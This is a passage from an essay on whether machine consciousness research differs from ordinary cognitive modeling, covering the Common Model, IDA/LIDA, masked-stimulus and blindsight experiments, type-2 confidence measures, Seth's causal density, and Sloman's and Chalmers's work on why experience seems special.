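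Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a physical system affects itself as a unified whole. Rosenbloom and colleagues compare such a system to a "problem space", an idea from Soar and Sigma. In a puzzle, the problem space consists of all the possible positions, or states, and the moves between them. The researchers could not work out whether the theory's causal structures correspond to relations within one state or across several.

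The last of these mappings is the least convincing. Integrated information theory is about the causal structure of the physical hardware, whereas a problem space describes what a program does. According to the theory's supporters, two computers running the same program could differ in consciousness if their circuits were different, and a problem space can't represent that difference.

The workspace mapping is much closer, but it omits the difference that the doorknob task showed. Rosenbloom and colleagues point to competition within each module over what enters that module's own buffer. Vision and memory could therefore both win in the Common Model, but not in Baars's theory.

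They conclude that access consciousness arises through working memory, and phenomenal consciousness through either recurrent processing or complex representations. They also think the Common Model is a useful level of description for relating the theories to one another and applying them to artificial agents. They present the mapping as a first step, and do not try to choose between the theories or implement any of them.

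### Redundant or unstated?

A critic can take the mapping as proof that the label "architecture of consciousness" is redundant. Researchers built Soar and ACT-R to explain memory, learning and problem solving, yet both already had most of what global workspace theory requires. If working memory does everything a global workspace does, a separate architecture of consciousness seems unnecessary.

One could also say that ordinary architectures already contained a theory of conscious access that nobody had noticed. The Common Model implies that information in declarative memory is unavailable to the rest of the system until it reaches working memory, which is very close to a claim about access consciousness. When we try to remember a name, we are usually aware of the name once it comes to us but not of the search that found it, as we would expect from the model if access happens in working memory.

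ACT-R's history fits this second reading. In the early 2000s Anderson tended to regard consciousness as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects, and the theory did not address it directly. By 2007 he had concluded that consciousness is the contents of the buffers, which were already part of ACT-R when he held his earlier view. He had also concluded that this was ACT-R's version of the global workspace, and even that running ACT-R models are conscious. The last conclusion belongs to strong machine consciousness, but the first two don't depend on it.

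The critic can use the same story, since a modeler could adopt Anderson's new view without changing any code. The important question is whether the view leads to predictions that the code alone does not. In the program, the buffers hold whatever the modules put there, but the claim that people can report what is in the buffers, and can't report what is only inside the modules, is about people and could be false. Psychologists could test it by looking for information that guides a person's choices as buffer contents should, but that the person can't report.

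Ordinary cognitive architectures contained the mechanism but only part of the theory, because they did not say which human states their buffers correspond to. Mapping buffers to human states doesn't complete the theory either, because the mapping fits too many theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory, for example, disagree about whether a person can experience something that never becomes available to the whole brain, and the Common Model is compatible with both.

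### What IDA adds that could be wrong

The difference matters more if the architecture of consciousness makes falsifiable claims. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their model agrees with experiments only qualitatively, whereas many ACT-R models predict people's response times and error rates. They also had not yet programmed the whole design, but they drew several hypotheses from it that have no counterpart in ACT-R.

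One difference is that an architecture of consciousness makes claims about when content becomes conscious. In IDA's cycle, a person recognizes a stimulus, works out its basic meaning and retrieves related memories before becoming conscious of it, and chooses an action afterwards. In the doorknob task, this order implies that people become conscious of their spoken answer only when they hear it, though many people would say that they had the answer in mind first. Baars and Franklin allow for this in more complicated situations, such as when the person is thinking of lying, by adding cycles that make the planned answer conscious before the person speaks. This is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute, because a modeler can always add another cycle.

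Franklin and colleagues suggest that consciousness is a series of separate moments with short gaps between them, and that each cycle takes about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Two years earlier, Baars and Franklin had conjectured that a full cycle might take at least 200 milliseconds, with as many as twenty overlapping cycles in a second. Evidence that awareness is continuous would count against the idea of separate moments, but the timing estimates are too loose for most experiments to contradict. ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycle is a claim about how quickly people make decisions, so it doesn't depend on whether awareness is continuous.

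Franklin and colleagues also use the model to explain why people can keep only a few things in mind. They propose that the limit comes from consciousness, because only one coalition can win at a time, and that the buffers have spare capacity. Psychologists usually attribute the limit to the size of working memory.

Franklin and colleagues' boldest claim is that every memory system depends on the conscious broadcast to be updated. This idea became central to IDA's successor, LIDA (the L stands for "learning"). The broadcast puts each conscious event into a temporary memory that lasts for hours, and some of these events later pass into long-term memory. It also strengthens the concepts people use to recognize things. Skills improve because the broadcast carries information about whether an action worked.

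The account of recognition is the most specific. Each time a concept appears in a broadcast, it becomes a little easier to activate, while concepts that rarely appear fade quickly. Someone you greet briefly at a party might enter your consciousness a dozen times, and you may not recognize them a few weeks later. If you talked for ten minutes, they would enter it about 3,000 times, at five cycles a second, and you would probably recognize them.

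ACT-R has a similar mechanism, in which a memory becomes easier to retrieve the more often and the more recently the person has used it. In ACT-R any use of the memory has this effect, whereas in LIDA the exposure has to be conscious.

Franklin and colleagues support their claim with experiments that compare conscious and unconscious learning. In one, people saw 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, without trying to memorize them, and later recognized them with 96 percent accuracy. Subliminal stimuli, which people don't consciously perceive, have small effects that fade much sooner. People can learn the rules behind a set of examples without realizing it, but in the experiments that showed this, they were conscious of the examples. It would be strong evidence against the model if people reliably formed lasting new memories, or learned to recognize new things, from stimuli that never became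 conscious.

If a programmer renamed IDA's conscious broadcast "winner distribution", the program would work exactly as before, but nothing would connect the winning content with what people are aware of, and the prediction about subliminal stimuli would disappear. The name "reportable content" would preserve the prediction, because Franklin and colleagues use accurate verbal report to decide what a person is conscious of. So the word "conscious" can be replaced here, provided that the replacement still refers to something about people. Baars and Franklin also suggest that the broadcast corresponds to phenomenal consciousness, but none of these predictions depends on that.

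To make the same prediction, an ACT-R modeler would first have to decide whether a picture shown too briefly for anyone to see enters the visual buffer. The architecture doesn't specify this. The modeler would need a theory of which stimuli people become aware of, and could not get one from the speed and accuracy of people's answers on ordinary memory tasks.

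## What separates modeling consciousness from modeling attention, memory or metacognition?

Cognitive psychologists already build computer models of attention, memory and metacognition (monitoring or judging one's own mental processes). If machine consciousness is a separate subject, something must distinguish its models from theirs. Gamez conceded that the two fields overlap and called cognitive modeling "more general" because it also covers cognition that has no link to conscious states. On this view, a model of how the brain splits a stream of speech into words is only cognitive modeling, since nobody is aware of doing it, while a model of deliberate planning could also be machine consciousness research.

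In practice, Gamez followed a different rule and included work that researchers had explicitly linked to consciousness. The survey left out Darwin, a series of robots built by Jeffrey Krichmar and Gerald Edelman, because they had not made that link. Gamez acknowledged that the robots' "reentrant" design, in which simulated brain areas constantly send signals back and forth, is associated with consciousness. The survey does include the neural simulations of Dehaene's group, which made the link. A survey needs some limit, and it is easy to check how researchers describe their work. But under this rule, Krichmar and Edelman could have brought their robots into the field by adding a sentence to their paper. If adding a sentence is enough, the relabeling objection is correct.

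### Seen and unseen

A better way to tell a model of consciousness from a model of attention, memory or metacognition is to ask what it explains. Baars recommended the contrastive method, which compares conscious with unconscious processing of the same or a similar stimulus. If a researcher flashes a word on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, people can usually read it. If a meaningless pattern immediately replaces the word, they say that they saw no word, but the word can still make them quicker to recognize a related one. The word is the same in both cases, so any difference in how the brain processes it may be part of what makes the first case conscious. A model meets this standard if it reproduces both cases and specifies the difference between them. A model of reading that covers only the visible word does not, however detailed.

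Reggia, Katz and Davis (2019), in *Modeling Working Memory To Identify Computational Correlates of Consciousness*, apply the same idea to mechanisms. They define a computational correlate of consciousness as any aspect of information processing that accompanies conscious cognitive activities but not unconscious ones. It is a functional correlate described precisely enough to program. Unlike a neural correlate, such as activity in a certain brain area, it could occur in a computer as well as a brain. Reggia and colleagues leave open whether the correlates cause consciousness, and say they are not trying to build a machine with experiences.

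The definition is hard to meet because the mechanism has to be absent from unconscious processing. For example, some researchers have proposed that conscious experience is characterized by attractor states, which are patterns of activity that a neural network settles into and then keeps. But it is easy to imagine similar states in the spinal cord circuits that produce rhythmic movement, which seem to work without consciousness. So attractor states in general do not qualify, and supporters would have to specify which kind does.

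### A network that plays cards

Reggia and colleagues proposed three correlates of their own after building a neural network that plays a matching game. The cards lie face down, and the player turns over two at a time, removing them if they match and turning them back if they do not. The aim is to remove all the cards in as few rounds as possible, so it helps to remember where each card is.

The network has parts for seeing the cards and pointing at them, a working memory, and a control module. The working memory stores each card's picture together with its location, so either can retrieve the other. When the network turns over a card with stripes, the stripes retrieve the location of the matching card if the network has seen that card recently. Older memories fade as new ones arrive.

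The control module stores a short program for each situation, such as having one card face up. Each step of the program opens or closes some of nine gates in the rest of the network. The gate on the pointing module multiplies each neuron's output by the gate's current value, *g*. When *g* is 0, the network does not point at anything, and when *g* is 1, the signal passes unchanged. Other gates determine whether the working memory stores the picture and location of the card in view. Reggia and colleagues call this mechanism top-down gating, because one module controls what others do in pursuit of a goal.

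The network solved all of the hundreds of games it played, in about as many rounds as people need. With 8, 12 and 16 cards it took 8.7, 13.0 and 21.2 rounds on average, while 34 people took 7.9, 13.5 and 18.9.

Reggia and colleagues then concluded that the essential mechanisms had been gating, sequences of attractor states, and connections that change strength after a single exposure. They think these mechanisms may be correlates of consciousness because psychologists and philosophers widely regard the operations of working memory as conscious. Gating is a plausible candidate, since people can usually say that they decided to remember something.

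But this procedure tests only half of the definition. It suggests that a task people perform consciously requires gating, but not that unconscious processes work without it. Someone driving home on a familiar route while thinking about something else also has to start some movements and hold back others. To show that gating is a correlate, Reggia and colleagues would need evidence that it plays no part in a similar task that people perform unconsciously. Without that comparison, "neural network with a gated working memory" fully describes the card player.

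### Attention

People are usually conscious of what they attend to, but things they do not see can also guide their attention, so a model of attention is not necessarily a model of consciousness. In *Object-Based Attention Without Awareness*, Norman, Heywood and Kentridge showed ten observers a grid of small striped patches that contained two rectangles. The rectangles differed from the background only in that their stripes ran at right angles to the stripes around them. Every patch switched between vertical and horizontal every 30 milliseconds, which hid the rectangles. Most observers described flickering lines or crosses, and none mentioned any objects.

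A white disc flashed at one end of one of two invisible rectangles, and then a red or green disc appeared. Observers pressed a button to indicate its color. They took 456.7 milliseconds on average when the colored disc appeared in the same place as the flash, 482.9 when it appeared at the other end of the same rectangle, and 488.8 when it appeared equally far away in the other rectangle. The six-millisecond difference between the last two is small but typical of such experiments, even when people can see the objects. It suggests that the flash drew attention to the whole invisible rectangle.

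Norman and colleagues then told the observers about the rectangles and asked them to say, in 384 more trials, whether any were present. Their average sensitivity was 0.01, where zero means they could not tell at all. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, argue that such a test must concern the exact feature that produces the effect. Here that feature was whether the flash and the colored disc shared a rectangle, so asking whether rectangles were present was not quite the right test. Norman and colleagues had already addressed this by asking 20 other people to judge whether the two discs shared a rectangle. These people could not tell, but they too responded faster when the discs shared one.

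A model of attention only needs to explain why the flash speeds up responses within the rectangle. If attention can follow the rectangles whether or not people see them, a model of conscious perception must also explain why people see them when the flicker slows to eight changes a second. Graziano's attention schema theory at least allows for attention without awareness, because the brain's simplified description of its own attention could omit something that attention is following.

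This evidence could be overstated. *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, a 2026 commentary on a different experiment, accepts that there is substantial support for separating attention from consciousness. It also warns that researchers find it more appealing to publish evidence of unconscious processing than failures to find it, so the list of things the brain supposedly does unconsciously tends to grow.

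Some psychologists think that attention and consciousness are much closer than these experiments suggest. Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Theories of Consciousness From the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View*, describe working memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active. A focus of attention within it holds three to five items, and only those items are conscious. Many brain areas funnel information into the intraparietal sulcus, a region of the parietal lobe. Cowan and colleagues therefore conclude that the seats of attention and consciousness are "one and the same". If they are right, a good model of the focus of attention is already a model of consciousness, and a separate field is unnecessary.

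Cowan and colleagues reconcile this view with unconscious attention by distinguishing the focus of attention from the processes that control it. They discuss patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and can respond to things they say they cannot see. A cue can speed up such a patient's responses to an unseen stimulus. Cowan and colleagues suggest that the cue makes other visual pathways more sensitive, but that the information never reaches the focus of attention. The invisible rectangles might similarly guide attention without entering its focus.

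Even this theory has to separate conscious from unconscious attention. The distinction would be empty if a person's awareness of something were the only evidence that it had entered the focus. But the focus holds only three to five items, so researchers could also test the theory by checking whether an unseen object takes up one of those places.

### Memory

Reggia and colleagues assumed that working memory is conscious. Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*. They flashed a small square in one of 20 places and followed it with a pattern that often made it invisible. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, their 17 participants had to say where the square had been and rate how clearly they had seen it.

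Participants who had seen the square chose its exact location 69.1 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. When they said they had not seen it at all, they were still right 22.4 percent of the time, and this barely fell after the longest delay. A second visible square in the middle of the delay made no difference. In another experiment, people also had to remember either one digit or five. Remembering five made their memory for unseen squares less precise but did not affect their memory for seen ones, so the two kinds of memory seem to share some resources.

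The 22.4 percent could have a less interesting explanation. Participants may sometimes have seen the square but rated it as unseen, or they may have guessed the location immediately and then consciously remembered their guess. To check, Trübutschek and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. When people saw the square, certain slow brain rhythms weakened over the frontal cortex for much of the delay, and the recordings carried information about the location. When the square was unseen, neither signal appeared during the delay. The recordings also showed no trace of the person's eventual answer until the response screen appeared, which counts against an early guess. However, people correctly located an unseen square in only a few trials, so the study could have missed a weak signal.

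Trübutschek and colleagues then simulated both cases in one network. Its neurons form a ring, and each responds most strongly to one position. When a square appears, the neurons for its position become active, and the connections between them stay stronger for several seconds. The pattern that hides the square then stimulates the whole ring. If this stimulation is weak, the neurons for the square's position become active again from time to time during the delay. If it is strong, they fall silent, but the stronger connections remain, and a general signal at the end often reactivates the right neurons. With the stimulation set near the boundary between these outcomes and random noise added, the neurons became active again during the delay in 2,035 of 4,000 runs and fell silent in the rest. In both groups of runs, the answers clustered around the correct position.

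Unlike a program that only stores locations accurately, this network models the contrast, because it produces both cases from the same kind of stimulus. But the network produces no reports. Trübutschek and colleagues call the first kind of run conscious because its activity resembles brain activity on seen trials. So the model explains how a memory can survive in two ways, but not why people can report only one of them.

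It is also possible that the unseen squares were not in working memory. *Working Memory and Consciousness* reviews a similar objection to earlier experiments by Soto and colleagues, in which people remembered the tilt of an unseen pattern. Their accuracy did not fall over five seconds, whereas working memory is supposed to start decaying after about four, so one critic suggested that the pattern was in a more fragile short-term store. Trübutschek and colleagues found no detectable decay for unseen squares either. If the critic is right, the experiments compare two memory systems, and we learn less from them about what makes the contents of one system conscious.

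Another experiment provides some of the missing evidence for top-down gating. *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* describes a memory task in which a cue showed which of two pictures mattered. When people saw the pictures, their brain activity during the delay carried information about the relevant picture only. When the experimenters hid the pictures from awareness, the activity carried information about both. People still did better than chance with the hidden pictures, but only if they could see the cue.

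This is roughly what we should expect if a gate selects what enters memory on conscious trials and is less selective on unconscious ones. The experiment did not test Reggia and colleagues' network, and other kinds of attention could explain the result. But they could run a similar test on the network by weakening the input from the cards and seeing whether it begins to store irrelevant ones, as people do. The simplest version of the network would probably fail, because its control module opens the gates according to a program, regardless of how visible a card is.

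### Being right and knowing it

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of performance in tasks where people give an answer and then rate their confidence. Type-1 performance is how often the answers are right, and type-2 performance is how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

One measure of type-2 performance is the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For every confidence level, the curve plots the share of right answers above that level against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

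Suppose two systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, so their type-1 performance is identical. Each marks its confidence in each answer as high or low.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with high confidence | 56 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Wrong answers with high confidence | 6 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.80 | 0.50 |

There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. For system A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 56 × 24 = 1,344 pairs. Another 672 pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,344 + 336) / 2,100 = 0.80. For system B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 441 pairs and 1,218 are tied, so the AUROC is (441 + 609) / 2,100 = 0.50. System B is highly confident in 70 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones, so its confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

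An engineer with no interest in consciousness could still want a system like A, for example to pass doubtful medical scans to a doctor. Machine learning researchers commonly measure calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is different from type-2 performance, though neither measure refers to consciousness. If system B reported 70 percent confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUROC would still be 0.50. If system A gave 99 percent for high confidence and 98 percent for low, it would be badly overconfident, but its AUROC would still be 0.80.

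Architectures with metacognition do not need the word "consciousness" either. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) would add three things to the Common Model: information in working memory about how each module is doing, such as whether a memory search failed or how certain its result is; a memory of past episodes; and a way to represent imaginary situations without confusing them with the real one. In one example, an agent playing Wordle thinks of "tripe". Signals from its memory modules show that the word is uncommon but very familiar, so the agent concludes that it was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle and rejects it. Laird and colleagues describe all of this as ordinary reasoning about the agent's own thinking and never mention consciousness.

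Many theorists think consciousness depends on a layer of the mind that monitors and controls the rest. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, however, Sloman (2008) avoids the word "consciousness", which he considers useless to science, and instead studies "meta-management" and particular kinds of self-awareness. There is also evidence that some metacognition is unconscious. *Metacognition* notes that people sometimes adjust their behavior after an error without reporting that they made one. A system can therefore monitor itself in ways that do not match what people mean by being aware.

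Blindsight is harder to describe without mentioning awareness. Patients can do well when made to guess about things in their blind field, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether a guess is correct. They resemble system B. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, asked people to bet on their answers, assuming that anyone who knows they are right will bet high to make money. GY, a well-known blindsight patient, bet high after only 48 percent of his correct answers about things in his blind field.

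The worked example shows why this figure is not enough. A cautious person might bet low on almost everything, including answers they are fairly sure of, so we also need to know how often GY bet high after errors. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* reports that changing the size of the stakes can raise or lower the share of high bets after correct answers, making people look more or less aware than they are. Type-2 measures are better because they also count bets after errors, but the stakes can affect these measures too.

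Modelers have reproduced blindsight in at least two ways. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a neural network trained on images that gives an answer and a confidence rating. To imitate brain damage, the researchers reduced activity in its first layer to one hundredth of normal. The network could still distinguish the images well, but its confidence no longer predicted whether it was right. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* summarizes work by Pasquali and colleagues, who used a second network that learns to bet on the first network's answers. They based this design on higher-order theories of consciousness, such as Rosenthal's.

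Both models reproduce the contrast, but only the second includes a mechanism from a theory of consciousness. A critic would say that the first is enough and that blindsight needs no special explanation, because a confidence mechanism that developed with normal signals may fail when signals become very weak.

The opposite of blindsight could help to decide between such models. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) analyzed 450 people who judged whether items followed a set of rules and rated their confidence. They used some of each person's answers to identify people who were performing at chance, then examined the remaining answers. These people were still no better than chance at the task, but they were more confident when they happened to be right. This result is hard to explain with any model in which confidence depends only on the strength of the signal behind the answer,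 because a signal good enough to guide confidence should also have improved the answers. A model of awareness should be able to lose either task accuracy or the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones while keeping the other.

### Is it only about report?

The most important criticism of these contrasts is that they nearly always depend on people's reports. Experimenters classify a stimulus as conscious if people report it and unconscious if they do not, so a model of the difference may explain only why some information is reportable. Reggia and colleagues admit that report is an imperfect criterion.

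Some of the brain activity on "seen" trials may come from reporting. Cowan and colleagues cite the finding that frontal areas are often active when people report an experience, but much less active when nobody asks for a report. A modeler who copied the full difference between seen and unseen trials might therefore model the process of reporting and mistake it for awareness.

Reports can also be wrong about what people saw. As *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* recounts, the psychologist Charles Eriksen pointed out long ago that cautious people may say "not seen" when they had a faint impression. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found that people who said they had not noticed an unexpected object could answer questions about it better than chance. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* describes a patient, SL, who seemed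 to have blindsight when she could choose only between "seen" and "guessed". When she rated the clarity of her experience on a finer scale, she did better than chance only if she reported at least some awareness.

If such cases are common, many experiments really compare clear awareness with faint awareness, and models should treat awareness as a matter of degree. Trübutschek and colleagues' simulation has two distinct patterns with a boundary between them, but their participants' accuracy rose steadily with how visible they rated the square.

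The criticism is less damaging to weak machine consciousness than it sounds. Access consciousness involves report as well as reasoning and control, so a model of it should explain reportability. The criticism is more serious for anyone who wants to explain phenomenal consciousness, because a person might experience something without being able to report it, and a contrast based on report would classify that experience as unconscious.

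Researchers can also test reasoning and control directly. In one task reviewed in *The nature of blindsight*, GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow that pointed left. He could give the direction of an arrow that he said he could not see, but he fell to chance when he had to reverse his answer, so he could not use the information to follow a new rule. A model that reproduced only his low confidence would not explain this failure.

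## Does consciousness modeling ask questions that cognitive modeling does not?

A critic can accept all the evidence about blindsight and masked stimuli and still say that psychologists explain such results without a separate field. Some defenders of weak machine consciousness therefore argue that the field is distinct because its researchers ask different questions. The mechanisms may be old, but researchers can use them to ask why a conscious scene seems unified, or why people think their experiences are impossible to describe. The relabeling objection would still succeed if cognitive modelers already asked these questions in other terms. One test is whether a cognitive modeler could have posed them without the concept of consciousness.

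### Explaining the general shape of experience

Much of the science of consciousness is a search for neural correlates, the brain activity that goes with a particular experience such as seeing red. In *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness* (2009), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that correlations can narrow down the possible explanations but can't supply one. Even if we knew which neurons were active whenever someone saw red, we would still have to ask why those neurons mattered. Seth proposes looking for "explanatory correlates", which are neural processes that account for a general property of experience. The paper concentrates on four properties:

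- A conscious scene is unified, because we experience it as a whole, and differentiated, because it has many parts and is one of a vast number of scenes we could have experienced.
- We experience the world from a point of view, usually somewhere behind the eyes.
- Experience has an emotional tone, which may be a passing emotion or a background mood.
- We experience ourselves as intending our actions and causing them.

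To work on the first of these, a modeler needs to measure how unified and differentiated a network's activity is. One measure Seth uses is causal density, the number of significant causal links in a network divided by the number of possible links. "Causal" here has a statistical meaning that comes from the economist Clive Granger. Unit A "Granger-causes" unit B if adding A's past activity improves a prediction of B based on B's own past and, in some versions, the past of all the other units.

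Suppose a network has four units, A, B, C and D. Each could influence the other three, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible links. The units form a ring in which A drives B, B drives C, C drives D and D drives A. At each step, a unit's activity is half its driver's activity at the previous step, plus fresh random noise with a variance of 1.

If we know A's past, the only thing we can't predict about B is its new noise, so our error has a variance of 1. If we know the past of B, C and D but not A, we also miss half of A's latest noise, which adds 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 and raises the variance to 1.25. A therefore Granger-causes B, and with enough data the link will be statistically significant. A also affects C, but only through B, so A's past doesn't improve our prediction of C once we know B's. Four of the twelve possible links are significant, so the causal density is 4/12, or about 0.33.

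| How the four units behave | Significant links | Causal density |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore one another | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| They all do exactly the same thing | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| They form a ring | 4 of 12 | 0.33 |
| Each has its own noise and drives all the others | 12 of 12 | 1 |

A network scores zero if its units don't affect one another, since it is differentiated but not unified. It also scores zero if its units move in lockstep, because unit A's past can't improve a prediction of unit B when B's own past contains the same information. This second network is unified but lacks differentiation, so both networks should score zero if a high score requires both properties.

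Murray Shanahan found a similar pattern in a larger simulation that Seth describes. As Shanahan strengthened the connections between clusters of simulated neurons, causal density peaked at an intermediate strength, where the clusters were partly coordinated but not synchronized. An older measure, neural complexity, registered nothing until the clusters started to synchronize, just as causal density began to fall. Seth thinks this is probably because neural complexity compares activity at a single instant and misses influences that take time.

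The last row of the table is awkward for this approach. The temperatures of four rooms that open onto one another could also score 1, because heat flows between all of them and each has its own drafts, yet nobody thinks the rooms have a unified experience. Seth does not claim that a high score makes a system conscious. But if the rooms can have the property it measures without any experience, that property can't fully explain why experience is unified.

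Seth is stricter about theories of voluntary action. According to the psychologist Daniel Wegner, people feel that they caused an action when a matching thought came just before it and nothing else seems to have caused it. Seth does not count Wegner's theory as an explanatory correlate, because it predicts when people have the feeling without explaining what the feeling is like. Causal density doesn't explain what unity is like either. One could reply that causal density at least has the same structure as the experience, since it is high only when the parts of a system are both distinct and connected.

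Researchers can use causal density without the concept of consciousness. *Investigating Driver Fatigue versus Alertness Using the Granger Causality Network* applies it to drivers who are becoming drowsy, and *Emergence of the Affect from the Variation in the Whole-Brain Flow of Information* applies a weighted version to brain recordings of people feeling different emotions. A cognitive modeler could also ask how a brain keeps its parts both specialized and coordinated. But without the concept of consciousness, the modeler would have no reason to treat the answer as an explanation of how a scene appears to someone, or to expect it to differ between waking and dreamless sleep.

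The same is true of point of view. Josh Bongard and colleagues built a four-legged robot that modeled its own body, used the model to find ways of walking, and revised the model after losing a leg. A roboticist can study this without thinking about consciousness, and Seth takes the robot as evidence that a self-model need not be conscious. But Seth also wants self-models to account for out-of-body experiences, in which people seem to see from outside their bodies. A critic could redescribe these as errors in estimating where one's eyes are. That would be a good functional description, but modelers would not have known to look for the errors if people hadn't reported the experiences.

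The program was far from complete in 2009. Seth found no model that gave an explanatory correlate of emotional experience, and no model at all of the experience of volition.

### Why a conscious model would be a worse tool

Seth wants these models to be weak. In *The strength of weak artificial consciousness*, also from 2009, he argues that it is circular to treat a model as conscious and also use it to discover the general principles of consciousness. Suppose a researcher thinks that high causal density produces consciousness, builds a robot with high causal density and declares it conscious. Studying the robot can't show that the theory is right, because the theory was the only reason for calling the robot conscious.

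Seth also argues that strong projects can put off comparison with data indefinitely. If a model of human vision makes mistakes that people never make, the modeler has to change it. But someone who believes that a robot is conscious can say that its kind of consciousness need not resemble ours.

The argument would not be circular if there were independent evidence that the robot was conscious. Biologists have made organisms with synthesized genes, which Seth counts as real life rather than a model of it. They can learn about life from these organisms without circularity because they can watch the organisms grow and reproduce. Nobody has an equally good test for experience. Seth does not rule out strong machine consciousness, and he allows that weak models might gradually become conscious as researchers make them account for more properties of experience.

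### Explaining why experience seems special

Seth's method relies on people's descriptions of their own experience. Some researchers instead try to explain these descriptions, including the common belief that experiences are private and impossible to put into words.

In 2003 Sloman and the philosopher Ron Chrisley described a machine that would have its own reasons for this belief. In Sloman's later summary, the machine can monitor several stages of its own perception, so it notices both the changing details of swirling water and that it is looking at a river. It sorts these internal states into categories without a teacher. The categories are "inherently private and incommunicable" because their meaning depends on the particular system that formed them.

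Suppose one of two such robots has learned to label a certain visual state K7. The label refers to whatever inside that robot causes it to apply the label, much as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. The robots can agree on the word "red" by looking at the same tomato, but they can't both look at a state inside one of them. The first robot can therefore use K7 reliably and still be unable to teach it to the second.

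An engineer could open the robot and list every image that triggers K7, so scientists can study the category from outside. This makes the proposal more useful, because they can understand exactly why the robot finds its own states impossible to communicate. But the machine was only partly specified, and Sloman's group had programmed only parts of the architecture it was based on.

Sloman defines self-monitoring narrowly, because on a loose definition almost every program is self-aware. Even a program that checks whether two stored numbers are equal has information about its own state. He requires monitoring that runs alongside the machine's other processes and keeps lasting, general descriptions, such as a record that the current problem is harder than earlier ones.

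Sloman then proposed a harder challenge, a "Turing test" for a robot philosopher. Some philosophers, such as David Chalmers, are convinced that qualia exist and need a special explanation, while others, such as Dennett, think this is a confusion. Since both sides have to agree that the dispute exists, an adequate theory of the human mind should give us a single design for a robot that could study philosophy and come to hold either view. Every feature of the design must have some use besides making the robot talk about qualia, such as helping it control its own thinking.

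This answers the incoherence claim well. Even if the concept of consciousness is as confused as Sloman thinks, researchers can still explain why people have it, just as a historian can explain why people believed in witches.

In 2010 Sloman wrote that no existing design came close to passing his test. A language model can now defend either view on request, but it learned the arguments from human writing. To pass, it would have to reach one of the views after noticing something about its own states, and its designers would have to explain how it did so.

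### The meta-problem

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers named this kind of question the "meta-problem". The "hard problem" is to explain why brain processes are accompanied by experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. Chalmers regards the meta-problem as, strictly speaking, one of the "easy" problems, because saying "consciousness is hard to explain" is a behavior, and scientists know how to look for the mechanisms behind behavior.

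Chalmers also requires the explanation to be "topic-neutral", meaning it must not mention consciousness. If we explained people's reports by saying that they notice their experiences, we would then have to explain the experiences, which is the hard problem. Even the reports can be reworded without mentioning consciousness, as "We have special properties that are hard to explain."

To identify which reports to explain, a cognitive modeler who studies what people say about consciousness has to know that people have the concept, but does not have to use it in the explanation.

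Chalmers also points out that few people find it mysterious that a brain can believe that Paris is the capital of France, while many find it mysterious that a brain can experience red. Yet we know what we believe as directly as we know what we see, and we cannot observe the brain mechanisms responsible for either. An ordinary model of self-monitoring, such as a robot that reports its beliefs and its perceptions in the same way, would not explain this difference.

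It is less clear how many people find consciousness mysterious. Chalmers assumed that these intuitions are widespread but acknowledged that there had been little research on the central ones. If only philosophers have them, modelers will be explaining a habit of thought particular to philosophers.

Graziano's attention schema theory is one attempt at an answer. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) begins with Bob, who says that there is a red apple in front of him. Bob can say this because his visual system uses light from the apple to build a simplified model of it, and that model affects the brain areas responsible for thought and speech. If Bob says that he has a subjective experience of the apple, his brain must contain information representing that experience too.

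Most theories of consciousness try to explain how neurons produce a feeling. Graziano argues that they also have to explain how the feeling could then affect neurons so precisely that a person can describe it. In attention schema theory, no feeling has to act on neurons, because what a person calls awareness is the brain's simplified description of its own attention, just as an apple's color is a simplified description of the light it reflects.

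Chalmers objected that Graziano had said surprisingly little about why this model should make awareness seem non-physical. A model that omits physical details is different from one that represents something as having none. Most people don't know how their computers work, but they don't conclude that computers are non-physical. Chalmers also doubted that attention is what the brain is modeling, since we seem to be conscious of things we are not attending to.

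### A program with opinions about its colors

Researchers have built agents with attention schemas, but the only program Chalmers knew of that tried to reproduce people's puzzling judgments about experience was a much simpler one by Buck Shlegeris. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes the program. Illusionists think that consciousness, at least as we usually conceive of it, is an illusion produced by the brain.

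The program represents each color it "experiences" as a number from 0 to 255 and stores it in memory. It answers questions using a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from a set of axioms. The theorem prover can't access the numbers themselves, only the differences between them.

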